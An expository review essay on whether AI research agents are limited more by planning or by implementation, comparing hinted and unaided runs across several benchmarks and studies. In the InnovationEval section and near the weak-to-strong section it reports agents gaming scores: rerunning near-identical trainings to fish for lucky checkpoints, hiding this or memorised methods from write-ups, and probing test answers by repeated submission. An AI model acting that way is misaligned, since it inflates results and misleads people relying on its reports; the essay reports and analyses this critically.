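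The hinted agent was also worse at keeping its best work. Agents could submit several times, and the last submission counted. With hints, the best submissions averaged 16.7, almost 3 points above the last ones, compared with a difference of half a point without hints. Hints lowered the average by 8 points when judged by best submissions, instead of 10 when judged by last submissions.

Five of the 20 tasks come from papers dated 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4 was released in 2025, so its training data may well have included those papers. If the agent already knew some of the methods, a hint could have helped it less or not at all, but that wouldn't explain why scores fell.

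The logs again show many failures that no plan would fix. One agent stopped a ten-hour training run because it seemed slow, although 21 hours remained. Another forgot that an earlier job was still using one of a machine's processors and started a training job that needed all of them. These cases show that Claude and the other agents implemented plans badly. The scores with hints are much weaker evidence that knowing the solution made the agents perform worse.

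### InnovationEval and SDPO

A year later, Epoch AI ran a similar test with much stronger models and far more computing time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results from InnovationEval, which so far covers only the paper that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method. In distillation, a model normally learns to imitate another model's answers, but in SDPO the model is its own teacher and learns from its earlier mistakes.

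Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the paper. Each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access, and was asked to develop a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI measured what share of SDPO's improvement over the existing method each agent achieved, so an agent gets no credit for leaving that method unchanged. This measure is much stricter than ResearchGym's normalised score, on which the baselines averaged 0.95.

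On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's improvement, Sol achieved 15% of the gain. Even this seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to, not from a new idea. Fable 5's method made no real improvement.

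Both agents inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best result, which can make even a useless method look good because scores vary randomly between runs. Their logs show that they knew the repeats would have this effect, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out. An experimenter who relied on these write-ups would have overestimated how well the agents did without a hint, and so underestimated how much a hint helps.

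These unaided results alone don't show whether planning or implementation limited the agents. The agents ran many experiments successfully, which suggests they had avoided the basic failures of the ResearchGym runs. They may have lacked an idea as good as SDPO, or had promising ideas and tested them badly.

### When the model already knows the paper

While Epoch AI was preparing its results, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models' training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Their runs were therefore an accidental version of the hinted condition, with the hint coming from memory.

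Astra scored highest of all the models, using a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its account of the work, but it had searched the starting code for the name. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorisation. Even so, Astra didn't match the original method.

Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. It then presented a different change, which added little to the score, as its main contribution. SDPO was a sound idea, so the experiments probably had a bug or poor settings, but the agent seems to have taken the bad results as evidence against SDPO itself. Grok 4.5 made the same kind of mistake in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiments.

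A researcher who supplies a published method in a hint also tells the agent, at least implicitly, that the method works. An agent that only remembers the method may lack that assurance, which would give it more reason to look for a bug when the first experiments fail. Fable 5.1 may have remembered how SDPO works without being confident that the method would succeed on this task. Deciding whether to persist with an idea is part of planning, so the model's failure isn't purely one of implementation.

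Astra's result is also hard to compare with Sol's because Astra is a newer and generally stronger model. Its higher score could reflect better coding as well as its memory of the paper. Separating these effects requires running the same model with and without the paper.

Owen and Bye therefore gave Fable 5 the paper's text, which they expected to help even more than memorising some of its details. Fable 5 still did not match SDPO. They conclude from this and from the runs with memorised details that carrying out ideas, not just finding them, remains a bottleneck.

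That conclusion is well supported. Fable 5 had a complete description of a working method, a large computing budget and a clear target, so the remaining shortfall must come mainly from implementation, apart from any essential details that the paper leaves out. But a shortfall doesn't show that implementation held Fable 5 back more than the missing idea did. Fable 5 achieved none of SDPO's gain unaided, and reaching either 10% or 80% of it with the paper would count as failing to match SDPO. At 80%, the missing idea would account for most of the original gap, while at 10%, implementation would be the main obstacle.

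## Plans from different sources, carried out by the same implementer

A hint can change an agent's score for reasons unrelated to the idea in it. The hint gives the agent more text to read and a definite task to start on, and may keep the agent working when it would otherwise have stopped. Scores on InnovatorBench fell after researchers revealed the solution, but any detailed instruction might have had the same effect. Testing this requires a third condition, in which the same implementer (the model or person who turns the plan into a result) receives either a placebo hint or a plan from a different source.

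The placebo hint contains no useful idea, so it measures the effect of receiving any hint at all. Comparing the expert's plan with one from a cheaper source, such as a second language model, shows whether the expert's plan is better.

Comparing two sources also requires fewer assumptions than comparing a hinted run with an unaided one. Suppose 80% of the expert's plans are sound, 40% of another model's are, and the implementer gets half of all sound plans to work. The success rates are then 40% and 20%. Their two-to-one ratio matches the ratio of sound plans, and it would be the same at any level of coding skill. The experimenter has to assume only that the implementer handles both sources' plans equally well, not that the expert is always right.

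But a weak implementer makes the difference much harder to detect. If it gets only 5% of sound plans to work, the success rates are 4% and 2%. By the usual statistical standards, an experimenter would need over 1,100 runs per source to detect this difference reliably, compared with about 80 for the earlier one.

### Empty, vague and specific advice

*Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested placebo hints directly. Its system, MLE-Ideator, pairs a coding agent with a helper model. When the coding agent is stuck, it can describe its problem, what it has tried and its goal to the helper. The helper also sees the record of the run, and replies with an assessment, one next action and a reason for that action.

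The tasks come from MLE-Bench, a collection of past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. A score of 0 matches the worst human entry and 100 the best. Each run could last up to 50 steps and one hour. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as both coder and helper, the average score over 51 tasks rose from 50.6 to 58.5.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues replaced the helper with fixed replies on 22 of the easier tasks. The empty reply said that the helper had no suggestions and that the coder should use its own judgement. The vague reply was "Keep improving the performance of your solution."

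| Reply to a request for help | Average of three runs | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| No helper | 69.7 | 72.0 |
| Empty reply | 68.7 | 72.8 |
| Vague reply | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Suggestion from Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 80.1 | 83.8 |

The empty reply made almost no difference, so being able to stop and describe a problem didn't help by itself. The vague reply accounts for about half of the average rise (5.3 of 10.4 points) and over a third of the rise in the best scores, though Zhang and colleagues describe its effect as slight. Coding agents like these often stop at their first valid solution, and the vague reply probably kept them going. If the empty reply had been the only comparison, the whole rise would have been credited to the helper's ideas. The table has no error margins, so the exact shares are uncertain.

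The specific suggestions still added about five points over the vague reply. Some of this gain may be leakage, because the suggested action could be a block of code. In a task to predict which online requests for free pizza succeed, the helper wrote out formulas that combined raw counts into more informative ratios, and accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.64.

The helper and the coding agent were both Claude Sonnet 3.5, so the rise also doesn't show that the agent's model lacked good ideas. The model evidently suggested better next steps when asked for them separately than it took while also writing and running code. An expert's plan might produce a similar rise by supplying ideas that the agent's model already has but doesn't use.

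### The same helper with a weaker coder

Zhang and colleagues repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, in each role. They also trained a version of Qwen3-8B to give better suggestions.

| Helper | Claude Sonnet 3.5 as coder | Qwen3-8B as coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.2 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 58.5 | 28.0 |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 58.4 | 29.8 |

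With Claude as the helper, the stronger coder gained 7.9 points and the weaker one, Qwen3-8B, gained 2.6. Since the helper was the same, the value of advice depends on which model carries it out. An experimenter who tested only Qwen3-8B might have concluded that Claude's suggestions had little value.

The proportional gains were 16% and 10%. In the two-probability model, a weaker coder should gain at least as much in proportion if its own plans are no better than the stronger coder's. Qwen3-8B's smaller gain suggests that it implemented the helper's ideas less well than its own, but it may instead have asked for help less effectively or started from solutions that were harder to improve.

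Swapping the coder changed the score by 25 to 31 points, while swapping the helper changed it by at most eight. The coder also did much of the planning, since it rarely called the helper in the first dozen steps, when it was choosing and building its first solution. The larger difference therefore doesn't measure coding alone.

The scores also leave out runs without a valid submission, unless all three runs on a task failed. So if a helper's ambitious suggestion kept a run from producing a valid submission, the average might not fall.

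### Human and AI ideas in research competitions

*MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) compared ideas from people and models on harder problems. It used seven competitions from machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2024, chosen because they called for new methods. A score of 0 matches the starting code and 100 matches the best human entry, so an agent that makes the starting code worse scores below 0.

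An agent built on GPT-4o attempted each task under three conditions: with its own ideas, with an idea from another agent that had used OpenAI's o1 to study the literature, and with a human idea from a leading paper or a top contestant's report. It usually had five hours per attempt, and the scores are for the best of eight attempts.

| Task | No added idea | AI idea | Human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
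| Finding actions in video | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Merging language models | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Learning from a few images | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Recommending products | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Predicting rainfall | 47.5 | 39.4 | 12.3 |
| Making a model forget data | −18.0 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Finding hidden triggers in a model | 10.4 | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| Average | 5.4 | 7.1 | 3.5 |

Human ideas raised the score on three tasks, lowered it on three and left one unchanged. On average, AI ideas score highest and human ideas lowest only when rainfall prediction is included. Without that task, the averages are −1.6 with no added idea, 1.7 with AI ideas and 2.1 with human ideas. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did well on rainfall prediction because similar solutions are easy to find online. If so, the human idea may have led the agent away from a method it could already code.

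A second analysis in the same paper favours human ideas. It counts an attempt as successful if it closes at least 5% of the gap to the best human entry, and measures the chance of at least one success as the number of attempts grows. Human ideas raised that chance more than AI ideas did. The two results are compatible because a very high score on one task counts the same as any other success. By the same threshold, the table has three successes with human ideas and two in each of the other columns, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion.

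The researchers also compared eight attempts at one AI idea with two attempts at each of four ideas, and found similar success rates. They suggest that extra attempts add little once the agent has a good idea, but the two-probability model offers another explanation. The weak coder described earlier (*d* = 0.5, *e* = 0.1) would succeed 28% of the time with one idea and 33% with four. The weak planner (*d* = 0.2, *e* = 0.5) would improve from 20% to 48%. A negligible difference therefore fits weak coding better than weak planning, unless the four ideas were so alike that they tended to fail together.

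Another agent on the benchmark, built on an experimental Gemini model, also appeared to be weak at coding. Its logs show that it fixed only 17.2% of the errors that occurred when it ran its code.

Outside ideas appear to help newer agents more. *AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a working recommendation algorithm, one graphics processor and 12 hours to improve it. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. With their own ideas, they improved the starting algorithms by an average of 16.1% across six tasks, mostly by tuning settings, changing the training procedure and combining several models. They did 13.35% better with ideas from recent research or human experts than with their own.

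Tian, Fang and colleagues conclude that generating ideas, rather than implementing them, is the key bottleneck. Their experiment supports the claim that better ideas help, but comparing the two bottlenecks would also require testing the agents' own ideas with better implementation. These agents could at least code well enough to benefit from the ideas, which GPT-4o often couldn't do on MLRC-Bench. The two studies used tasks too different to show how much agents improved in the year between them.

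### Agents that scored higher with their own ideas

*AI-Researcher* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents did better when they chose the idea themselves. The system reads the literature, writes and tests code, and produces a paper. In 22 guided tasks, it received the central idea of a published human paper, without technical details or results, along with 15 to 20 references and the data. In six open-ended tasks, it received only the references and data and had to find its own idea.

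Five language models rated each AI-written paper against the human paper on a scale from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better). The first two columns below give the average ratings from the conference version.

| Judge | Given the idea | Own idea | Given the idea, adjusted for field |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.53 | −0.23 | −0.45 |
| o1-mini | −1.09 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| o3-mini | −1.51 | −1.22 | −1.49 |
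| Claude 3.5 | −1.58 | −0.65 | −1.34 |
| Claude 3.7 | −1.70 | −0.95 | −1.31 |
| Average | −1.28 | −0.78 | −1.09 |

All five judges rated the open-ended papers higher. Tang and colleagues suggest that instructions may restrict the system's creativity, and that without them it chooses directions better suited to its coding ability.

The two sets of tasks weren't matched, however. Three of the six open-ended tasks were about recommender systems, compared with five of the 22 guided ones, and most judges rated the system's guided papers highest in that field. The last column shows the guided ratings reweighted to match the mix of fields in the open-ended tasks. Reweighting reduces the average difference from 0.50 to about 0.31, and for o1-mini the difference disappears. The remaining difference is based on only six open-ended papers. On the one open-ended task about diffusion models, three of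 the five judges rated the paper below the average for guided papers in that field.

The available evidence suggests that the prescribed ideas were not harder to implement than the system's own. On a smaller set of tasks, a model that checked the code for correctness gave an average score of 2.5 out of 5 when the system received the idea and 2.25 when it used its own. These scores are also evidence against the suggestion that the system's own ideas suited its coding ability better. However, the difference is small, and each score measures how well the code matches the plan it implements, so a simple idea and an ambitious one could receive the same score.

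Differences in judging more likely explain the remaining gap. In a guided task, the judge compares an expert paper and an agent paper with the same central idea, so the agent's can look like an inferior copy. In an open-ended task, the agent's paper has a different idea and can earn credit for novelty even if the experiments are no better. Tang and colleagues tested their judges on pairs of accepted and rejected conference papers, and most judges picked the accepted one over 80% of the time. But that doesn't show whether they treat a copied idea and a new one fairly. On MLRC-Bench, o1's ratings of how innovative a solution was had almost no correlation with how well it worked (−0.06).

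A fairer test would use the same tasks in both conditions and score the results directly. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with 60 research tasks from 11 scientific fields. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, agents averaged 50.9 with a full procedure, 29.1 when told only the method and 26.6 when they had to choose the method themselves. The instructions in AI-Researcher were closest to the method-only condition, since they gave an idea without technical details. On matched tasks, being told what to try improved scores slightly.

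Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents mainly struggle to turn a method into a working procedure. But the 21.8 points that the full procedure added may include a lot of leakage. In one task, the procedure supplied the governing equation, its numerical form and the steps for solving it.

ASI-Bench also has a rough placebo, a fourth condition in which the agents chose their own method but received plausible, irrelevant information. They averaged 27.0, almost the same as without the information, so extra text by itself had little effect. This placebo doesn't test the effect of encouragement or of following someone else's instructions, because the added text wasn't presented as advice.

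### Ideas that suit the implementer

Other work gives some support to the idea that agents work better with their own plans. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models for ways to improve two training programs. One used GRPO to teach a small model mathematics, and the other was based on the NanoGPT speedrun. An automated system then turned each idea into code and ran it.

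Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas for GRPO, 84% produced a valid result when it coded them itself, compared with 42% when GPT-5 coded them. On the speedrun program, the figures were 90% and 78%. A model may leave out details that it would fill in correctly but another coder would get wrong. GPT-5 also completed fewer of its own ideas than the Claude models did of theirs, so weaker coding in this set-up probably explains some of the difference.

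The system couldn't repair a program that crashed during training, which may have made the differences larger than they would be for an agent that can debug. Still, a comparison of sources can favour whichever one writes plans that suit the implementer. *TasteVal* also uses a fixed coder, so its results could have the same bias.

Training a model to produce ideas can make this bias stronger. Si, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B with rewards based on how well its ideas performed, and gave no reward when the code failed. At the start, 51 of 128 ideas for the speedrun program were versions of two simple changes, and by the end 119 were. The average result improved because fewer ideas failed, but the best result did not improve.

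The trained helper in MLE-Ideator may have learned partly in the same way. It earned a reward only if the coder could apply its suggestion in a single step and the score improved. After training, it suggested more changes to the input data and fewer changes to the model or how the model was trained. It matched Claude's average score as a helper, but this doesn't show that its ideas would be as good as Claude's for a coder with more skill or time.

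### Human implementers

Skilled people can carry out ideas that an agent would fail to code. In the study by Si and colleagues described earlier, 43 researchers implemented human and AI ideas about prompting language models. Each researcher chose preferred topics, received a random idea on one of those topics without knowing whether it came from a person or an AI, and had three months to implement it.

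The participants could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method, and they had to report every change. Fifty-eight other researchers reviewed the finished code and papers. The table compares their ratings, out of 10, with reviewers' earlier ratings of the written proposals.

| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
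| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Ratings of the human ideas barely changed, except for the overall score. Ratings of the AI ideas fell by between one and two points on every measure, significantly more than those of the human ideas. The AI ideas' lead before implementation was also significant, but the human ideas' lead afterwards was not, when each idea counts as one data point. The study is therefore much better evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas than that human ideas lead to better research.

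Poor implementation probably doesn't explain the fall. Reviewers rated the code equally good for both groups (3.58 out of 5) and the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas (6.48 and 6.42 out of 10). The people who implemented AI ideas spent less time on them (94 hours compared with 113) but knew their topics slightly better. An agent's failure with a human idea on MLRC-Bench could be due to the idea or the code, but when a competent researcher faithfully implements an idea and it hardly beats a basic prompt, as happened with one AI idea for making models more empathetic, the idea itself is probably weak.

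One participant was also assigned an idea so vague that they had to invent much of the method, so the researchers ended that project and left it out. An agent might have filled the gap without mentioning it, and its score would then have reflected a plan that the original source never wrote.

Six AI ideas called for human evaluations that participants replaced with automatic ones, usually to save time and money. One proposed asking native speakers to rate a model's answers, which was a major reason reviewers were excited about it. None of the human ideas needed this change. Removing the six ideas didn't change the main result, so impractical evaluations explain only a small part of the fall.

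Reviewers also considered more factors once they had results. Before implementation, they often assumed that a method would work, and few commented on the design of the experiments. Afterwards, nearly all of them discussed how well the method performed, and many noticed missing comparisons or heavy use of computing resources. This would lower ratings for any idea with hidden weaknesses, and the AI ideas seem to have had more of them.

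The way the agent selected its ideas may have contributed. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it generated 4,000 initial ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The ranking probably overestimates the ideas it places highest, so they are likely to do somewhat worse than their ranking suggests once implemented, even if the typical AI idea is no worse than the typical human one.

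Human implementation is too expensive for most benchmarks. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, the study's 43 projects cost about $114,000, not counting computing and reviews. The ideas had to be feasible within three months, so the results may not apply to research that involves training large models.

The AI ideas in that study also came from a model that had been given no experimental results. In their later work with automated coding, Si, Yang and colleagues gave models the results of earlier ideas before asking for new ones. Within ten rounds, the best idea for GRPO raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student's 68.8% on the same problem in a Stanford course. On the speedrun program, the best idea cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, while the human record was about two minutes.

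## Directions assigned at the start and decisions made during the run

A hint given only at the start of a run leaves every later decision to the agent, including how to interpret each result, when to drop an approach that isn't working, and how to divide the remaining time and computing power. These decisions are also planning, because they determine what the agent tries next. In the HumanEval run, an expert's advice to "use reinforcement learning" would not have settled how to spend the hours left after the first training run timed out.

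*TastyBench*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, divides research taste, the judgement behind such choices, into strategic and tactical taste. Strategic taste is choosing which problem to work on, and tactical taste is choosing how to solve it, including designing experiments and interpreting ambiguous results. In most of the studies described so far, the researchers had already chosen the problem, so a hint supplied one tactical decision out of many.

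The two-probability model can mislead an experimenter because it leaves out these decisions. Suppose success requires a sound starting plan, four correct decisions during the run, and correct code. An agent has a sound plan half the time, and gets each later decision and the code right 80% of the time. It makes all four decisions correctly in 41% of runs (0.8⁴), so it succeeds in 16% of runs unaided (0.5 × 0.41 × 0.8) and 33% with an expert's starting plan. The two-probability model would give *d* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.33, making coding look like the bigger limitation. But perfect coding would raise the unaided rate only to 20%, while an expert who supplied the plan and also made the later decisions would raise it to 80%.

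A low score with a hint can therefore reflect poor decisions during the run as well as poor coding. The InnovatorBench agent, for example, stopped a training run that only seemed slow, and better code wouldn't have prevented that.

### Starting directions for a team of agents

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested how much direction agents need at the start. Their agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's imperfect labels. The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. In the main experiment, a model with 4 billion weights learned to judge which of two chat replies people prefer, using labels from a model about an eighth of its size. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak teacher's result and that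 of the same student trained on correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel and sharing their findings and code reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

Each agent in that team started with a different, deliberately vague research direction. According to Blockchain News, one direction was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to give some training examples more weight than others. A second team of nine had no assigned directions. The directed team improved much faster and finished with a higher score. Blockchain News reports that the undirected team scored about triple the human result, which would be roughly 0.7.

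The directions seem to have helped by keeping the agents on different kinds of ideas. Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into 11 families and used Shannon entropy to measure how evenly the team was spread across them. Entropy is zero when all nine agents work in one family and about 3.2 bits when each works in a different one. The directed team stayed spread out, while the undirected team soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, where a model learns from its own predictions.

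Assigning different directions can help a team even if those directions are no better than the agents' own. If each direction has a 20% chance of being sound, there is an 87% chance that at least one of nine independent directions is sound (1 − 0.8⁹). If all nine agents follow the same direction, the chance is still 20%. A single agent given one of the nine might gain nothing. Wen and colleagues say it is debatable whether research needs taste or just diversity, so the directed team's higher score is weak evidence for the value of expert judgement.

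During development, Wen and colleagues tried giving agents more detailed guidance through a fixed workflow, in which an agent proposed an idea, planned it, wrote the code, ran a short test, trained in full and analysed the results. Agents did better with no workflow. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, agents following the workflow rushed into full training, whereas agents left alone first ran a small experiment to check the assumption.

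Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse with these than with vague directions. Many of the ideas were again versions of self-training, and many that sounded principled failed in practice. Agents committed to an idea kept using computing time on it after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have changed direction. These findings come from development logs, not full-scale tests. An expert's specific ideas might also have done better than Claude's.

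Wen and colleagues see another advantage in an agent that can read its own training logs. A search program that receives only scores may abandon a whole direction because one run became unstable, while an agent can find the cause, correct the settings and try again. But agents don't always do this. Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO, a method known to work, after a few bad results.

The comparison between the two teams used only one team per condition. The high scores also need some caution because the agents could submit to the test as often as they liked, and some exploited this, for example by trying many random starting points and keeping the one that happened to score highest. Some worked out the correct answers to individual test questions by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. When the researchers tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training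 systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

### Directing every experiment

TasteVal tests direction given throughout a run rather than a single plan. The model or human expert under test, called the Researcher, decides on every experiment, and a fixed coding agent, called the Coder, carries it out and reports back. The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data, training language models and predicting human preferences. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

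Jaffe and Sherburn keep the real tasks secret but describe one they didn't use. The Researcher must pick 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection, and the score is its average prediction error across the languages. In the sample exchange, the Researcher first asks for an equal share of each language with no filtering, repeating the Zulu and Basque texts because there are too few. The Coder builds the selection, trains the model and reports the error for each language, and the Researcher decides what to change next.

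The rules prevent most leakage between the two roles. The Researcher may not write code or specify low-level details, and it never sees the Coder's programs. The Coder may not suggest experiments, interpret results or fill in important gaps in a description.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach the same score

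If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. When two runs end at different scores, the comparison uses the lower score. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. The comparison is somewhat harder for the models because their figures are averages over six runs per task.

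| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score relative to expert | Experiments proposed per run | Experiments cancelled per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 | 23.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 | 25.3 | 0.1 |
| Best human expert | 1.00 | 1.00 | 48.8 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 23.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 37.2 | 0.2 |
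| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 44.0 | 0.3 |

Opus 5.5's multiplier has a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably more efficient than the experts, but by an uncertain amount. The intervals for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both include 1. Each Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Better direction has so far reduced computing time much more than it has raised final scores. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. Final scores doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant change in the trend. The two trends can differ because scores usually rise quickly at first and then flatten. If an expert needs 20 hours to get most of the way and another 20 for the last few points, a model that ends only slightly higher may have passed the expert's final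 score halfway through its run.

The experts were still better at some of the decisions that a one-time hint doesn't cover. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. Experts also cancelled 11% of the experiments they proposed, compared with 7% for Opus 5.5 and under 1% for GPT-6 Astra. While experiments were running, the experts asked about the Coder's progress a median of 28 times per run. In about a third of the model runs, the model never asked, and in the rest the median was four.

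More thinking between experiments may improve these decisions. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to keep working until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often predicted results and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment, and it cancelled 3.4 experiments per run instead of 1.3. Its compute multiplier was 1.38 times its value with the standard scaffold, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no improvement.

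### Research taste or metric optimisation

A common objection to such benchmarks is that they measure how well an agent improves a given number, which is only part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which appeared two months before TasteVal, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write, "Agents can't hill-climb their way into choosing a set of candidate hypotheses." They also argue that agents can't learn from a score what evidence would settle a question or when to start over.

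Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this about their own benchmark, TasteVal. They state that it doesn't test the choice of problem, and that progress on it has come from "shallow and moderate optimization". They had a language model compare 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature. Most submissions from less efficient runs only tuned an existing method, while most from more efficient runs combined several. None contained a new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, of which 20% tuned an existing method, 72% combined existing methods, and 8% changed an existing component. The tasks apparently didn't require invention, at least within 40 hours, so they can't be used to tell whether models are worse at inventing than people.

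Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how much the models depend on a clear target. On four tasks, they removed the validation scores and told the Researcher only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts' results came from the version with scores, so the test doesn't show how people would have done without them. Still, a multiplier of 0.54 suggests that Opus 5.0 can direct research without being shown its score. It usually built its own test from public data that it guessed would resemble the hidden data.

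Evidence on how well AI chooses research problems is mixed. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Zhong and colleagues found nearly the reverse in computer science, where AI proposals matched human papers more often on the problem than on the approach. The two results are compatible because choosing the same problem as other researchers is easier than choosing a better one. Experts also disagree about what is worth doing. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, researchers agree with the benchmark's preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

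### The strength of the coder

Jaffe and Sherburn used Claude Opus 4.8 as the Coder throughout TasteVal and didn't repeat the main experiment with another. They warn that a different Coder could change the multipliers and the speed of the trend. Models and experts used the same Coder, so its mistakes affected both, but not necessarily equally.

Suppose one Researcher proposes a bold method that earns ten points if it works, and another proposes a safe one that earns four. With a Coder that successfully implements the bold method 30% of the time and the safe one 90% of the time, the first Researcher averages 3.0 points and the second 3.6. With a stronger Coder that succeeds at the bold method 80% of the time, the first averages 8.0, while the second can never exceed 4.0. The ranking reverses even though the plans are the same. In MLE-Ideator, the same helper's advice raised the score of the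 stronger of two coders by three times as many points as it raised the weaker one's.

The comparison of Opus 4.8 with and without a separate Coder doesn't settle the matter, because the same model wrote the code both times. Without the separate Coder, Opus 4.8 did about three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often, and it was slightly more likely to chase random variation in the scores. A Claude Coder may favour plans by other Claude models, but that can't explain the whole ranking, since GPT-6 Astra did better than Opus 5.0.

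Communication may have affected the experts more. A monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of their experiments per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, mostly because the descriptions left out necessary details. Rejected experiments used no computing time, and the rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing. But an expert who is used to settling details while coding may be at a disadvantage when every experiment needs a complete written description.

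### A research question without a plan

Kirgis and colleagues removed the target score. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent receives the main question of a good paper that isn't yet public, so it can't find the human answer online or remember it from training. The paper's authors review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

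They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first paper's question was whether researchers can break a language model's persona into separate traits, then measure and control them by changing the model's weights. The second's was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data without knowing the right answers. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw scaffold and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credit.

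The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers without help. The only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in OpenClaw itself. Most of the 12 co-authors surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving the first a score of 2 out of 6 and the second a 1.

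By contrast, Opus 4.8 came close to the expert baseline on TasteVal. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the missing score alone, but with a score after every experiment, the agents would have known when they were making no progress.

Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. Kirgis and colleagues trace the failures to what happened next and identify five kinds, four of which involve planning during the run.

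| Failure | Example | Planning during the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what publishable research requires | Drawing broad conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets | Yes |
| Uncreative responses to problems | Answering criticism by narrowing the claims and adding caveats | Yes |
| Failure to backtrack | Keeping the same overall approach through repeated negative reviews | Yes |
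| Poor awareness of resources | Finishing with over half the model budget unspent | Yes |
| Instruction drift | Exceeding the page limit and ignoring rules about exploration | Mostly no |

Instruction drift is mainly a memory problem. On a long run, the scaffold has to shorten the record of earlier work, so the agent can lose track of its instructions. This affects planning when the agent forgets a rule about how to spend its time.

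The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods to test. When the first showed encouraging early results, the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Much later, it gave a rival method the same training budget, and the comparison overturned the paper's main claim.

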